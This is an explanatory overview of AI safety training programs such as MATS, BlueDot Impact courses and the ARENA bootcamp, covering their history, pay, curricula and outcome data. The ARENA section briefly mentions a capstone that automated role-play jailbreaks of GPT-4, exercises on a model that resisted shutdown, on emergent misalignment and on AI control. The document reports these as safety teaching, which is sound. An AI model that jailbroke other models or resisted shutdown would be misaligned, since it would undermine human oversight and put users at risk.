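# Training programs and fellowships for entering AI safety research

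## The kinds of program and how they developed from 2015 to 2026

AI safety research is technical or policy research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Technical researchers measure what AI models can do, study the computations inside them and look for ways to make them behave as intended. Policy researchers work on laws, standards and international agreements. Training programs for newcomers to this work have emerged since 2015. They range from reading courses of a few weeks to salaried posts of up to two years. Nonprofits and volunteers started the early ones, and AI companies later added their own.

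Many AI safety researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofits like Redwood Research and METR, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, or in university groups. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the home page of the field's largest research fellowship, lists all of these among the employers of former participants. Frontier labs also do capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer, so a newcomer who joins one may end up doing either kind of work.

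Ordinary degrees and hiring produced few AI safety researchers, because at first there was hardly anyone to learn from. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), fewer than five people were working full-time in mid-2014 on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A doctoral student needs a supervisor who knows the topic, and an employer wants to see similar past work. Someone who had read a book about AI risk and wanted to help could get neither the supervisor nor the experience, and might spend months reading scattered blog posts just to find out who was working on what.

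The field is much bigger now and many organizations are hiring, but entry is still hard. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, discussed the reasons in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. One reason is that senior researchers have little time. A mentor may have an hour or two a week for a beginner, which is too little to run an apprenticeship alone. A program handles admissions and provides an office, money and day-to-day help, so the mentor can spend that time on research. People in the field call this field-building, which means increasing the number or ability of people in a field, as opposed to doing its research.

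### The usual sequence

A newcomer who took every step would start with a course, reading set texts and discussing them each week. They would then join either a bootcamp, a full-time course of a few weeks that teaches practical skills through exercises, or a part-time project in a small team. Next they would enter a mentored research fellowship, a paid placement of several months in which they do a research project under an experienced researcher. Programs admit people in cohorts, groups that go through one round together. Fellowships such as MATS divide each cohort into streams, each with its own research topic and a set of places under one mentor or mentor team. Organizers can grant an extension, a further funded period, to fellows whose projects they judge worth continuing. After the fellowship and any extension, the newcomer would take a job or start a new organization.

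The table gives current examples. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the terms of programs open to outsiders as of 4 November 2026. The other entries are based on MATS's call for its winter 2027 cohort and its *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, and two third-party listings, Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program* and Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*.

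| Step | Example | Length | Pay | Latest intake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy | Weeks, part-time | None | Applications closed 8 November 2026 | Larkin |
| Bootcamp | ARENA | 4–5 weeks | None, but free travel, housing and meals | 5 October–6 November 2026 | Larkin |
| Part-time project | AI Safety Camp | 3 months at 10 hours a week | No salary | 27 projects, January–April 2026 | Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker |
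| Fellowship | ERA | 10 weeks | Stipend, meals and transport | Starts 18 January 2027 | Larkin |
| Fellowship | MATS | 12 weeks, then an optional 6–12 months | $6,400 a month with housing and meals; $7,680 a month in the extension | 120 fellows in summer 2026; next cohort starts 19 January 2027 | MATS; Longterm Wiki |
| Fellowship | LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total | Next open cohort June–September 2027 | Larkin |
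| Fellowship | Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | January 2026 | Constellation |
| Residency | MATS Residency | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | Up to 30 people a year | MATS |
| Job or new organization | Research post, or founding a nonprofit or company | Open-ended | Salary, or funds the founders raise | Depends on vacancies and funding | – |

MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month for autumn 2026, which matches the $1,250 a week on its home page and on Larkin's map. It lists a higher stipend for winter 2027, $19,200 for the whole 12 weeks, or $1,600 a week.

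Many people skip steps. Neither Astra nor MATS requires earlier experience in AI safety, according to Constellation and MATS's *Autumn 2026*, so an engineer or a physicist can go straight into a fellowship. However, Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, concluded from his talk with Kidd that MATS in practice requires some tangible research output. A person who already has a thesis or a published experiment can therefore skip the earlier steps, while a person without one may need a part-time project to produce it. People can also move in the other direction, since AI Safety Camp accepts people who have finished MATS as project leaders.

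When someone moves from one program to the next, the first program may not be the reason. The counterfactual effect of a program is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without it. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that comes from who was admitted rather than from what the program did. A fellowship that admitted only people who were about to be hired anyway would have an excellent placement record and almost no counterfactual effect.

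### Retreats and camps, 2015–2019

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that approached alignment through mathematics, started the first program to find staff. In July 2015 it had a research team of three. Interest in alignment had just jumped. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 had brought leading AI academics together with people worried about long-term risk, and Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants. MIRI responded with six summer workshops and a summer fellows program for computer scientists and mathematicians, which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills. MIRI said it wanted to "loosen our talent bottleneck" and find more people who could do its style of research.

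The format lasted until at least 2019. The 2016 round took 16 days and had 14 attendees, from undergraduates to assistant professors, according to MIRI's *2016 Summer Program Recap*. The fifth round, in August 2019, was a two-week retreat in Bodega Bay, California. By then MIRI also ran a five-day workshop for computer scientists about every two months. Fellows learned MIRI's own view of the problem, which made sense for recruiting but was less useful to someone who wanted to train neural networks or write policy.

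AI Safety Camp was started by people trying to enter the field. Linda Linsefors wanted other aspiring researchers to work with, and in November 2017 she looked for them at a London conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. A handful of volunteers took up her idea of renting a house and doing research together. The organizers had noticed that few experts had time to train anyone, so they designed a format that needed very little expert time. Participants proposed the topics, formed their own teams, prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together in person for ten days. They had to believe already that the problem was important, and the camp did not try to persuade anyone.

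AI Safety Camp's organizers had planned a small pilot in a 12-person flat in Gran Canaria, but they received 32 applications and booked a whole hostel. *AISC 1*, their summary sheet for April 2018, lists 20 participants in five teams. Experts were scarce, however. Many senior researchers were slow to answer when the organizers asked them to advise, and the teams had to find advisers themselves. The camp has since moved online, and leaders with some research experience now propose the projects and choose their own team members.

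### A course, a bootcamp and a mentor, 2021–2022

Retreats and camps suited people who already knew the subject. A reading group in Cambridge, England, struggled to keep people who did not. It discussed a technical paper or blog post at each meeting, and newcomers stopped coming because they could not follow. The regulars also had to keep explaining the same basics. In response, Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student in Cambridge, wrote a structured curriculum, which the Cambridge organizers tested between January and March 2021 with ten leaders of local groups from around the world.

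They opened the next round to the public that summer as AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The course ran online, with seven weekly discussions in groups of about five and an optional project afterwards. One organizer had expected about 50 applications, but more than 250 arrived, perhaps partly because so many people were under lockdown. The course took 168 participants and 28 facilitators. Facilitators had to understand the readings but did not have to be leading researchers, so this kind of program could grow much faster than one that depended on experts. The organizers later founded BlueDot Impact, which runs similar courses today.

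People who finished the course still had no way into research. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) created MATS to fill that gap, with a grant from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In the autumn of 2021, SERI asked the Cambridge course's facilitators to recommend promising participants, interviewed them, and paid those it chose for a six-week trial at ten hours a week. Each of them wrote a clearer and fuller version of an existing piece of alignment research. Evan Hubinger, the only mentor at the time, read the results and decided who would go on to two months of original research with him. SERI's call for the winter 2022 cohort listed 17 mentors.

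The MATS trial was called ML Alignment Theory Scholars because the program was then devoted to theory, which SERI explained as reasoning about alignment from first principles without running experiments. MATS now spells out its name as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but mostly uses the initials. It has left Stanford to become an independent nonprofit, MATS Research, and calls its participants fellows instead of scholars. Its seven tracks now include experimental work, policy and biosecurity.

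Redwood Research was addressing a shortage of practical skill, since many people understood the arguments about AI risk but had never built a modern AI model. Its post *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* announced three weeks of free training, offered with Lightcone Infrastructure, another nonprofit, from 3 to 22 January 2022. Participants learned a standard programming library for neural networks, rebuilt the language models GPT-2 and BERT from scratch, and trained models of their own. The organizers expected to invite about 20 people and ended up with 28. Redwood's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* announced a planned round of about 40 for that August.

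### The loss of FTX money, and what followed, 2022–2024

Much of this growth relied on a few wealthy donors, and one of them, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX executives had set up a philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, with $30 million earmarked for AI safety, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Only weeks before the bankruptcy, SERI had named the Future Fund as a possible source of grants for MATS alumni. The programs survived but had less room to expand. In the summer of 2023, MATS was short of money and allocated its limited places mentor by mentor, taking 60 scholars under 15 mentors. It is hard to say how much of that shortage was due to FTX's collapse.

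New programs in these years built on earlier ones. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, drew its curriculum partly from Redwood's bootcamp and partly from a deep-learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton, according to ARENA's report on its second round. That round began in London on 22 May 2023 and lasted six weeks. Redwood had recommended its bootcamp even to people who would go on to do theory, whereas ARENA aimed to train research engineers, who build and run experiments. ARENA held the course in offices MATS was using so that participants could talk to people already doing research.

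The Astra Fellowship followed in January 2024. Its organizer, Constellation, runs a shared office in Berkeley and had helped run the Redwood bootcamp there. Staff from several safety organizations already worked in the office, so fellows could work alongside their mentors and possible employers. Constellation offered about 20 places for the first cohort, which ran from 8 January to 1 April, and hosted a shorter visit for established researchers at the same time.

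### Company fellowships and salaried places, 2026

Frontier labs have long supplied mentors to outside programs, and Anthropic's mentors still share a stream at MATS. By the January 2026 round of Astra, Anthropic and OpenAI also had their own safety fellowships. Constellation, which works with both companies on these fellowships, lists three of Astra's mentors as taking part through their employer's program. One attraction for a company is presumably that it can watch a possible recruit do research for months before making an offer. Anthropic has since sought more senior people too. Larkin's map for November 2026 includes a new Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

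MATS grew quickly over the same period, from about 446 alumni when Kidd gave his interview in January 2026 to 631 when it advertised its winter 2027 cohort later that year. It moved from two cohorts a year to three and held its first autumn round from 28 September to 4 December, with a new track for people who want to start organizations or run programs. MATS says it added the track because the field's bottleneck is "increasingly organizational", meaning that trained researchers need organizations to work in, and someone has to build and manage them.

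MATS's other addition is the Residency, announced in August 2026. MATS designed it for problems that take years and don't fit well in a 12-week fellowship, such as how to oversee AI systems whose work people can no longer check themselves. It is also for people who are ready for a safety job but held up by geography or an employer's hiring cycle. Residents choose their own research agenda and consult advisers as needed, with no mentor in charge. They get health insurance and a pension plan, and academics can apply to spend a sabbatical there.

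## Introductory courses

BlueDot Impact, which grew out of the Cambridge reading group, runs free online courses that it describes as the world's largest introductory courses in AI safety. Its main course is AGI Strategy, a 25-hour introduction to where AI development is heading, what could go wrong and what people could do about it. According to the course's home page, most people start with this course, and recent participants have included teachers, lawyers and community organizers as well as engineers.

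### From application to certificate

A strong CV does not guarantee a place. According to *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* (Ang, 2026), BlueDot Impact has turned down people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and has accepted people with modest titles who were already writing, building things or applying for jobs. BlueDot wants a plan more specific than "apply for fellowships", which appears in dozens of applications every round. It also treats the application as a sample of how someone would contribute to a discussion. It now rejects more than half of applicants, up from about a quarter in 2022, when it made 342 offers to 450 applicants.

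Accepted participants say when they are free, and BlueDot places them in a group of about eight. AGI Strategy has five units, each with three hours of reading and writing followed by a two-hour Zoom discussion. Part-time participants do one unit a week for five weeks, while those on the intensive version cover the same content in five days, one unit a day. The intensive version suits someone who can set aside a week, though it leaves only an evening to think over one topic before the next.

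Each group has a facilitator, who does little explaining during the session. Chris Strahle, who leads biosecurity groups, described the job in a guide that BlueDot Impact published in August 2026. Two days before a session, Strahle reminds everyone to do the reading and asks which exercise each person is preparing, so that they don't all pick the same one. Participants put quotations and open questions into a shared document, and spend the first few minutes of the call commenting on each other's notes. They then explain their exercises to each other in pairs and discuss them as a group. Strahle writes out answers beforehand, because having one for comparison makes it easier to challenge a participant's reasoning. When someone talks for more than a minute or two, Strahle raises a virtual hand, and the speaker has about 30 seconds to finish.

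This kind of teaching depends on participants doing the reading. Strahle used to let unprepared participants listen in silence, but found that they still disrupted the session and often came unprepared the next time. Strahle now asks them to reschedule.

In the last unit of AGI Strategy, participants choose an area to focus on and make a plan for contributing to it. In September 2026, BlueDot Impact listed a one-page write-up of the plan as optional. Those who complete the course get a digital certificate.

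Anyone who wants to do a technical project applies separately for a 25-hour sprint. Participants work on their own project, join a weekly one-hour call with an AI safety expert and about eight peers, and publish a blog post at the end. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, past participants have reproduced findings from METR and fixed bugs in TransformerLens, a code library for studying the internals of language models. Applicants must already be comfortable writing code, because the mentors help participants choose and refine a project but do not teach programming.

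### From one alignment course to four courses

The course that Richard Ngo wrote was much simpler. In 2022 it was a fixed reading list with a few open-ended questions per discussion, and the organizers did not know who was doing the reading or turning up. They mainly wanted future technical researchers, and in their call, *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, they were most interested in software engineers and students of technical subjects. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course with a colleague, had planned to keep doing research alongside it, but demand grew so quickly that teaching took over. He and his colleague founded BlueDot in August 2022 and added governance and biosecurity courses in 2023.

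By March 2024, according to an outline from BlueDot Impact, the alignment course had separate sessions on several technical methods. One covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Another covered scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check. A third covered mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior. Participants then spent four sessions on a project.

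In September 2024 BlueDot Impact was running two 13-week courses, one on alignment and one on governance, that shared almost two-thirds of their content. People who took both complained about the repetition. Applicants could wait three months for a start date, and the length of the courses made it more likely that something would come up and force them to drop out. Some people who already worked in AI safety did not take the courses because they did not want to do a project. A BlueDot staff member proposed moving the shared introduction and the project into their own courses, but acknowledged that fewer people might do a project if they had to sign up for it separately.

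BlueDot Impact tried a short standalone introduction, which *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* advertised as three hours of work a day for five days. A bigger redesign followed in 2025. OpenAI had announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, in December 2024, and its results had surprised even experts. BlueDot concluded that its courses "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming" and interviewed more than 50 people in the field. It then planned a set of courses around defense in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that one can fail without disaster.

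The table describes the courses as of November 2026, based on the current course pages, including BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* and *Frontier AI Governance*, and on the deadlines on its home page. The length of the biosecurity course comes from an older BlueDot Impact summary.

| Course | Subject | Length | Apply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | Where AI is heading, the main risks and possible responses | 25 hours over 5 days or 5 weeks | 29 November |
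| Technical AI Safety | Training safer models, testing them for dangerous abilities, interpretability and control | 30 hours over 6 days or 6 weeks | 22 November |
| Frontier AI Governance | Laws, institutions and international coordination, with mostly US examples | About 40 hours over 6 days or 6 weeks | 15 November |
| Biosecurity | Preventing, detecting and responding to pandemics, including attacks that use AI | About 30 hours | 15 November |

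Technical AI Safety now covers most of Ngo's technical topics. AGI Strategy replaces the old introductory weeks, and the project sprint replaces the final ones. BlueDot also offers The Future of AI, a self-paced introduction that takes about two hours and requires no application. It had planned a course called Defensive Engineering for people building protective systems, but that course is not one of the four BlueDot now runs.

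### Enrollment, completion and facilitators

BlueDot Impact has grown quickly. Its *About us* page lists 400 participants in its first course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 in total by 2026, so more than half of the total dates from 2025 or later. Its AGI Strategy page gives a higher total, 12,000. Both totals include biosecurity students, and BlueDot does not define "trained", so they may also include people who started a course but did not finish it.

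The most detailed completion figures are BlueDot Impact's, for its 2024 alignment course. In the round that began in June, 67% of participants attended session 8, near the end of the taught part, and 50% completed a project. BlueDot rated 56% of those projects as high-quality, so a little over a quarter of participants produced a high-quality project. In the March round, 71% attended session 8 and 36% completed a project. These rounds lasted about three months, and the rates could be quite different for a course of five weeks or five days.

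BlueDot has also made attendance easier to track, and it breaks up groups when too few people come. This keeps the remaining participants with active peers, but it makes the surviving groups look better than the course as a whole.

A shortage of facilitators used to be the main limit on growth. In 2022 the organizers were messaging people they knew at the last minute to ask them to lead a group. By 2024 BlueDot had begun recruiting Teaching Fellows, who work at least half-time and lead five to ten courses each. With eight people in a group, one Teaching Fellow can teach 40 to 80 participants. Candidates must lead a mock discussion, and BlueDot gives those it selects further training.

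BlueDot calls its facilitators experts, but as in the Cambridge rounds, they need not be leading researchers. Strahle, for example, trained as a doctor, spent a year and a half as a management consultant, and led biosecurity groups while moving back into that field. This would be a bigger problem if participants relied on the facilitator to judge new research.

Students pay nothing because donors cover the cost. BlueDot Impact put this at roughly £440 per student in 2022. In its June 2024 funding appeal, it expected the cost per student to fall from £1,200 in 2023 to £550 in 2024.

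### University groups and self-study

Many students study the same material through a university group. BlueDot Impact estimated in June 2024 that about 100 student groups were running versions of its courses, including groups at Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and Stanford. Under terms BlueDot set out in February 2026, a group can adapt the curriculum without asking permission if it credits BlueDot and makes clear that it is running the course itself. A local organizer with enough experience can instead arrange an official cohort. BlueDot then pays the facilitator, but participants must be accepted through its normal application process.

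Local groups let people meet in person and keep seeing each other afterwards, but running one can be a lot of work. The organizer of an eight-week course in Christchurch, New Zealand, wrote in *I made an AI safety fellowship* that it took about 150 hours. Around nine people came each week, which makes roughly 17 hours of organizing per regular participant. A group can also take much less time. In *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, Dillan offered an hour's discussion a day for five days in late summer 2026, half the live time of BlueDot's own intensive course.

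People can also study alone, with no application or deadline. BlueDot's readings are free online, and the AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook, covers risks, governance and technical methods. A textbook has a consistent vocabulary and order, which is hard to get from a list of articles by different authors. But a reader studying alone can misunderstand an argument without anyone noticing, or stop before finishing.

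Better exercises can help with the first problem. *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, a participant's account of another introductory course, describes an exercise in which people write down everything they remember after each reading, before looking back at the text. The participant began to read more actively as a result. Although anyone can read BlueDot's materials, Ang recommends applying mainly for the access to other people, which includes a community of more than 8,000, individual advice, and grants for projects or a change of career.

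### What a course can do

Participants in BlueDot's June 2024 course said that the curriculum gave them a solid overview of the field and that the discussions helped them understand it, meet people and keep up with the work. A software engineer who later took the Technical AI Safety course describes similar benefits in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*. The engineer had already done some reading but came away with "a working map" of areas they had not looked at seriously, and changed what they were working on after the interpretability unit. An overview like this is useful even to people who never do research, because it lets them follow technical arguments and see where their skills might fit.

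A course can also motivate people to enter the field. When BlueDot followed up with its 2022 students, it found 20 working in AI safety who had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied.

Courses are also a way to find talented people. BlueDot identifies promising participants during a course and introduces them to employers and fellowship organizers. In 2024 it was sharing data on participants with Anthropic, Constellation and the research institute GovAI to help them recruit. Someone who had been reading alone may get a useful introduction, or may find out after 25 hours, rather than after quitting a job, that the field is not for them.

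A short course cannot teach someone to do research. A researcher has to choose a question, get an experiment to work, notice when a result is wrong and decide what to try next, and learning to do this takes months of practice with feedback. Even the project sprint is only 25 hours, about 5% of the time in a 12-week full-time fellowship. BlueDot's governance page says its course does not include a research placement, but its technical page describes that course as "designed to make you a strong candidate" for fellowships such as MATS and Astra. This claim is plausible for an experienced engineer who only lacks knowledge of the field, but less so for a complete beginner.

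### Criticism of the curricula

The easiest criticism to support is that curricula go out of date. BlueDot Impact said this about its own courses in 2025 and has kept revising them since. In April 2026, the fourth unit of its AGI Strategy course was called Defence in Depth and took participants through the layers of safeguards one by one. By September, a broader unit on strategies for the transition to AGI had replaced it, and the first unit had a new topic on responding to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Student groups do not automatically get these changes. BlueDot complained in 2024 that many groups were using old versions, and it now gives them access to its discussion documents.

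The charge that the courses are one-sided also has some basis. AGI Strategy opens with a unit called The Race to AGI, so participants begin from the premise that companies are racing towards something very powerful. Ang says that the course does not cover biased hiring software, fairness measures or the full range of harms from current AI, and refers people interested in those subjects elsewhere. A course has to leave things out, and a narrow one can go deeper, but a newcomer who has read nothing else may take one community's priorities for the whole subject. Everyone in the discussion has also passed an application process that favors people who already share those priorities.

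BlueDot's programs now include more disagreement. The September version of AGI Strategy covers alternative strategies and has a topic called "Examining the objections", although these come after the unit on how AI could cause harm. Participants in the governance course are asked to argue against themselves. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes a residential experiment with 24 people, held from 31 August to 3 September 2026, in which participants read primary sources and debated positions assigned by the organizers. An assigned debate makes people work out the best case for a view they may not hold, which ordinary discussion among like-minded people often does not do.

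The remaining complaint is that BlueDot moves people towards jobs too quickly. Ang tells applicants to ask themselves whether they will fully act on the course within six months. On its home page, BlueDot promises a career in AI safety "fast" and claims that 25% of graduates get impactful roles within six months, without explaining how it calculated the figure. This approach suits people who have been reading for years and need a push. It is riskier for people who have just encountered the arguments, because they could leave good jobs for a fashionable topic before learning enough to judge whether the work is useful.

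BlueDot's more recent advice, summarized in its *About this blog*, is to start from a problem you want to solve instead of the jobs that are open. A November 2026 post on the blog is titled "Don't just get a job, solve the problem". This is better advice for choosing a direction, but it does not slow newcomers down much, since BlueDot also tells them to pick a problem "and get going". Its new Deep Field Fellowship gives them more time. According to BlueDot Impact's *Programs*, people who have already decided to work on AI safety will spend eight weeks in San Francisco from 1 February 2027 learning about the field full-time, with flights, housing and food covered.

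## Engineering bootcamps

Engineering bootcamps such as ARENA teach the practical skills newcomers need for interpretability research, including how to program a neural network, examine its internals and work out why an experiment failed. They follow a pattern that Redwood Research set in 2022 with its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB).

### From MLAB to ARENA

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Ned Ruggeri, who co-founded the coding school App Academy, designed MLAB for people who already programmed well and knew roughly a year's worth of university-level applied mathematics. About two-thirds of the participants in the first round were students. According to Redwood Research, participants spent around eight hours a day on pair programming, in which two people work through an exercise together, in addition to lectures and readings.

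In the first week, participants used the PyTorch programming library to rebuild an image-recognition network. They then wrote a simple version of PyTorch itself, concentrating on backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to change each number in a network to reduce its errors. The second week covered language models. The third covered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and training across several processors. An optional fourth week was for projects.

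Participants were surprised that so little of MLAB's curriculum was about alignment. Shlegeris thought alignment research on AI models needs basically the same skills as understanding the models in general, so people could learn how the models work first and apply that knowledge to alignment later. He also thought the best curriculum for machine-learning jobs outside Redwood would be "not that different". MLAB therefore prepared people for capabilities work too, and Redwood relied on admissions to find applicants who wanted to work on alignment or other causes in effective altruism.

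Redwood Research hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first round of its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). It ran one more round and then stopped, though it offers the curriculum on request. By then the material had spread. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, taught at an MLAB spin-off in Boston in early 2023, and most of ARENA's first chapter was still based on MLAB exercises when he wrote *How ARENA course material gets made* (2024).

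### ARENA week by week

ARENA teaches about 30 people at a time at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that also houses Apollo Research and several fellowships. Participants do about eight hours of preparation before they arrive. A typical day starts with a lecture, followed by exercises in pairs. Anyone who gets stuck can call a teaching assistant through Slack. At the end of the day, participants fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their comments on pair programming to match them with people they work well with.

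The first week is an optional review of neural networks, which 25 of the 27 people who started ARENA 8.0 in May 2026 attended. The second week covers transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) and interpretability. Participants build a transformer and then study its parts. For example, they look for induction heads, which detect that a sequence has appeared before and predict that it will continue the same way.

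Many exercises come from published papers. McDougall first reproduces a paper's main result, then splits the code into small functions and leaves some for participants to write. He adds hints where he got stuck and tries to end each section with a graph or model output, which is more satisfying than passing a test.

In the reinforcement learning week, participants write one agent that estimates how much reward each action will bring and another that makes small adjustments to how it chooses actions. They then apply similar methods to language models, using human feedback or answers that a computer can check. The following week covers evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Participants write a multiple-choice test, run it with software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and build agents that use a language model to carry out tasks.

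In the last week, participants do a capstone project, usually replicating a paper and sometimes extending it. O'Rourke and McDougall describe a 2023 project that automated a method of getting GPT-4 and two other models to produce harmful answers by having them play a character. The method worked across 43 categories of misuse. The last week also includes careers talks and conversations with former participants.

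### A worked exercise: building GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, but later language models share much of its design. The exercise is to write a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, without using anyone else's transformer code.

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of 768 numbers for each one. It then adds information about each token's position. The lists pass through 12 blocks with the same structure, each with two main parts.

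The first part is attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, the program computes a query and compares it with the keys for that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches, the more information the program copies from that key's token. In "I live in France, and I speak", attention can carry information about France to the word "speak". The second part is a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, transforms them and reduces them to 768 again, according to Modular's *Feed-forward network (MLP)*.

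Both parts add their result to the existing numbers instead of replacing them. Modular's *Transformer block* gives the rule as:

x = x + sublayer(layer_norm(x))

Here x stands for the lists of numbers, layer_norm rescales them, and sublayer is either attention or the feed-forward network. After the twelfth block, the program turns the last token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary and predicts the token with the highest score.

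Participants can check their code by loading GPT-2's trained weights into it and comparing its predictions with the original model's, which should be the same. *Building GPT-2 from Scratch*, an online walkthrough of a similar exercise, uses the sentence about France, which GPT-2 continues with "French". If the predictions differ, participants have to find the mistake. A common one is letting attention use later tokens, which gives the model access during training to the word it is supposed to predict.

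Someone who has done this knows where each step happens inside the model, and therefore where to read or change a value in an interpretability experiment. They have also practised keeping track of large arrays of numbers, which can be difficult. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) could follow the mathematics but kept getting stuck on how the arrays' dimensions were rearranged. One ARENA 8.0 participant said that the day spent on GPT-2 felt like months of learning in a few hours.

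### What ARENA added in 2026

The older curriculum taught people how models work but had little on how they misbehave. McDougall's *New ARENA material* (2026) announced a chapter on alignment science with five sets of exercises, each taking one or two days. In one, participants study emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly much more widely. In another, they examine a model that resisted being shut down and test whether it was misaligned or had misunderstood the task. In a third, they build an AI agent that questions another model over a long conversation to draw out harmful behavior.

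ARENA also added interpretability exercises, more reinforcement learning for language models, and an introduction to AI control, which covers safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. Participants in ARENA 8.0 liked the new material, but there was a lot of it. The alignment science sets alone would fill at least a week. ARENA still kept the program at five weeks for its ninth round in autumn 2026 and put some of this material in the interpretability week. That week was already crowded in the eighth round, when some participants got only about halfway through.

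### Results from two cohorts

ARENA surveys participants before the program and on its last day. The table compares the January–February 2026 round with the May–June round. All scores are average self-ratings out of 10.

| Measure | ARENA 7.0 (29 finishers) | ARENA 8.0 (26 finishers) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
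| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Confidence that AI safety is the right field | 8.3 → 8.7 | 7.4 → 8.7 |
| Overall enjoyment | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Estimated time to learn the material alone | 9.4 weeks | 9.6 weeks |

The gains are similar in both rounds, although the later group finished with lower scores. That group was more academic, with 12 people who had doctorates or were working on them, and ARENA suggests that researchers from other fields were more aware of what they didn't know. That may be right, but each round had fewer than 30 people, so a few cautious raters could also have lowered the average.

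Scores for specific tasks rose further. In ARENA 8.0, confidence in building the second kind of reinforcement learning agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6. Confidence in building a simple transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 gave themselves full marks. These questions are more informative than the general ones because people can judge whether they could write a particular program more easily than how much they know about a field.

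The ratings still measure confidence, however. As people learn more about a subject, their idea of what an expert knows may change, so a 6 in June may not mean the same as a 6 in May. ARENA asked participants afterwards whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most in the eighth round thought so, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make their improvement look bigger than it was. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted measures other than self-reports, including standard criteria for judging capstones. ARENA's 2026 reports still rely mainly on the two surveys, and adding a practical test at the start and end would be a clear improvement.

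There is also no comparison group. ARENA chose its 2026 participants partly for technical ability and commitment to AI safety, and such people might have improved a good deal over five weeks anyway. The estimate of 9.6 weeks is meant to address this, but participants had to guess how long they would have taken to learn the material alone. The estimate also excludes the capstone, so it should be compared with the four taught weeks rather than the full five, which puts the participants' estimated saving at about five and a half weeks. They estimated that reinforcement learning would have taken them 3.3 weeks alone and evaluations only 1.3, and felt they could have learned much of the evaluations material independently.

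One participant in the eighth round said ARENA helped mainly because it "provided the structure and motivation for [learning] to actually happen", rather than because it made learning faster. Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. ARENA puts its exercises online for free, but people who try them alone can stall. One reader who commented on McDougall's announcement had taken a long break from the course. Without ARENA, someone like that would probably not finish the curriculum, so the program does much more than save them a few weeks. Its effect could be smaller for a disciplined learner. The surveys cannot show how many participants were in each group.

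The job results are weaker evidence. Six of the 26 had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety at the end of ARENA 8.0, but all six had their offers before the program began, so ARENA did not get them hired, though it may have helped them do those jobs better. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which came about through ARENA or LISA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither person had been hired yet.

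Meeting people in the field may matter more in the long run. When asked about the most valuable thing they gained, participants mentioned skills 18 times and personal connections 12 times. They rated working at LISA 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learned the most about the field over lunch and dinner.

### Shorter bootcamps

ARBOx, run by the Oxford AI safety group OAISI, compresses ARENA's syllabus into two weeks. Its fourth round ran from 28 June to 10 July 2026. Participants had lectures in the morning and pair programming in the afternoon, and were due to build GPT-2, learn basic interpretability and replicate some recent alignment research. Reinforcement learning got only a brief introduction, which is a loss because ARENA participants thought it would take them longest to learn alone. OAISI planned a stream for people interested in non-research work but dropped it.

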